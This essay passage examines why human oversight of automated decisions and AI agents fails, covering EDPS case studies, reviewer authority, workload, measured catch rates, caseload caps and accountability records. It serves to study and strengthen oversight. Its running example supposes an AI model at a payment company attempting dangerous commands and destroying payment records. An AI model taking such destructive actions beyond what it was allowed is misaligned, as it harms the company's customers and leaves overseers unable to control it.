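The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that can make human oversight fail.

| Subject | Mistaken assumptions | A case from the report |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | It will operate only in expected conditions; it will hand control to a person in unusual ones | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
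| People working with the technology | Automation does not influence judgement; a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; operators have authority to decide; people and machines work better together; operators have the means to override the system; explanations improve oversight; oversight can make up for a poor system | The makers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch unsafe treatment advice, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it |
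| People's behaviour | Operators know what to do; they are able to do it; their intentions fit the task | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

The cases show how each assumption can fail but not how often, because the EDPS chose them to illustrate its points. Most also involve decisions about individual people, such as welfare claims, rather than agents that act on their own. Still, the list helps explain why the hold rate should be a separate term in the formula, since several of the assumptions concern reviewers who might recognise a bad decision but can't do anything about it.

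### What makes a refusal hold

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different kinds of help. Advisers could change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An adviser in such an office might see every case and recognise every mistake without correcting any.

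A reviewer therefore needs both formal permission to refuse and confidence that refusing won't be punished, even if the action later turns out to have been safe. If the payment company criticises its developers for delaying an urgent repair when they refuse a command, but never for approving a bad command, they will learn to approve. A better rule would make each refusal take effect immediately and require a written reason from anyone who wants to reverse it.

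Some agencies do the reverse and require staff to justify any departure from the algorithm's advice or get a supervisor's approval for it. This may prevent careless overrides, and Green considers it worth testing, but it also makes rejecting the advice more work than accepting it.

Authority helps only if reviewers want to use it well. The EDPS describes a European Commission Joint Research Centre study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness. A reviewer whose bonus depends on finishing the payment software may likewise approve a risky shortcut that an outsider would refuse. For the most dangerous actions, it would make sense to use a reviewer who doesn't share the team's deadline.

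Reviewers also need time. If checking a code change properly takes ten minutes and a developer receives 80 a day, the reviews would take more than 13 hours. More authority would not solve this, so the company has to reduce the number of changes, add reviewers or accept that some changes will go unchecked.

Reviewers need enough information to act on a problem as well as recognise it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information about the system and too little training on it, and they struggled to override it in an emergency. These failures contributed to two fatal crashes. Similarly, a developer who sees an AI agent behaving strangely needs to know which processes to stop, and whether stopping them will also stop customers' payments.

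### Measuring reviewers or limiting their work

Green would require agencies to test human oversight and show that it works before they rely on it. They could start with cheap experiments on members of the public, then test the professionals who will do the job, and keep monitoring them after the system goes into use. These tests would measure the overseers' catch rate.

Airports use software called Threat Image Projection to keep measuring how well screeners detect weapons. It inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends planting test items like these and auditing how often people follow a system's advice. In Spain, an audit found that police officers followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95 percent of cases. That figure could mean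 that the officers deferred to the algorithm or that the algorithm was reliable.

The EDPS also discusses having two people review important decisions. If each independently catches 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, and either can refuse, together they catch about 25 percent. This doubles the labour and still misses three quarters of dangerous actions, so adding a second reviewer can't make up for a badly designed review. A second reviewer makes more sense for a few major decisions that each person has time to examine.

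Naito argues that a human can properly review only so much, that AI output will grow beyond this limit, and that better supervision can't close the gap. He therefore proposes daily caps on caseloads, a ban on approving cases in batches, regular changes of task, and limits on how much of an AI system's output an organisation may adopt. These would apply where errors are very harmful and no mechanical test can verify the work.

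A cap would do little for reviewers who, like Anthropic's testers, miss most dangerous commands even when rested. Naito's stronger point is that a cap also limits *m*. If the company may run only a fixed number of risky actions, a weak but reassuring check can't lead it to run ten times as many. This works only if actions above the cap wait for review. If they run without it, the cap just reduces the share of actions reviewed.

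Naito supports the cap with a theoretical argument rather than a trial, and he assumes that automated tools can't raise the limit because people must verify the tools too. This assumption is probably too pessimistic where a tool can filter out most harmless actions. A cap would also be expensive for a company whose agents take millions of mostly harmless actions a day.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests varying human involvement with the stakes. People would set the system's goals, monitor it while it works, and review its overall results, but they would approve individual actions only above a certain value or when the actions affect vulnerable people. A company could combine this with Naito's idea by capping only the actions that need approval, though it would still need to measure how well its reviewers judge those actions.

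### The value of a check that catches little

Even a weak check can provide a warning. If an assistant attempts ten dangerous actions in a month, and reviewers have an independent 13.6 percent chance of catching each one, there is a 77 percent chance that they catch at least one. Most of the others will take effect, but a company that investigates every refusal has a good chance of discovering the problem that month, while a company that only blocks the command loses most of this benefit.

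Approval can also help people hold an organisation to account, because it records who allowed an action and what they knew, and gives anyone harmed a person to question. But if the approver has neither enough knowledge nor real influence over the outcome, the record mostly identifies whom to blame. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing automated work, concludes that overseers need both, and warns that decision support can undermine their responsibility when it gives them wrong advice.

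Htin proposes spreading legal responsibility more widely. Organisations that use AI would have to design the reviewer's job around human limits, which could include deliberately slowing approval. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust, and both would have to monitor and report failures. In some cases, courts would presume a developer negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Such standards could become a formality if they don't require evidence that the oversight works.

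For the payment company, a useful record would therefore show, along with the developer's approval, who decided to use the assistant for live payments, the measured catch rate at the time, how many commands the developer had to review that day, and who overruled any refusals. If the assistant then destroyed the payment records, investigators could tell whether the developer had been careless or had never had a realistic chance to stop it.
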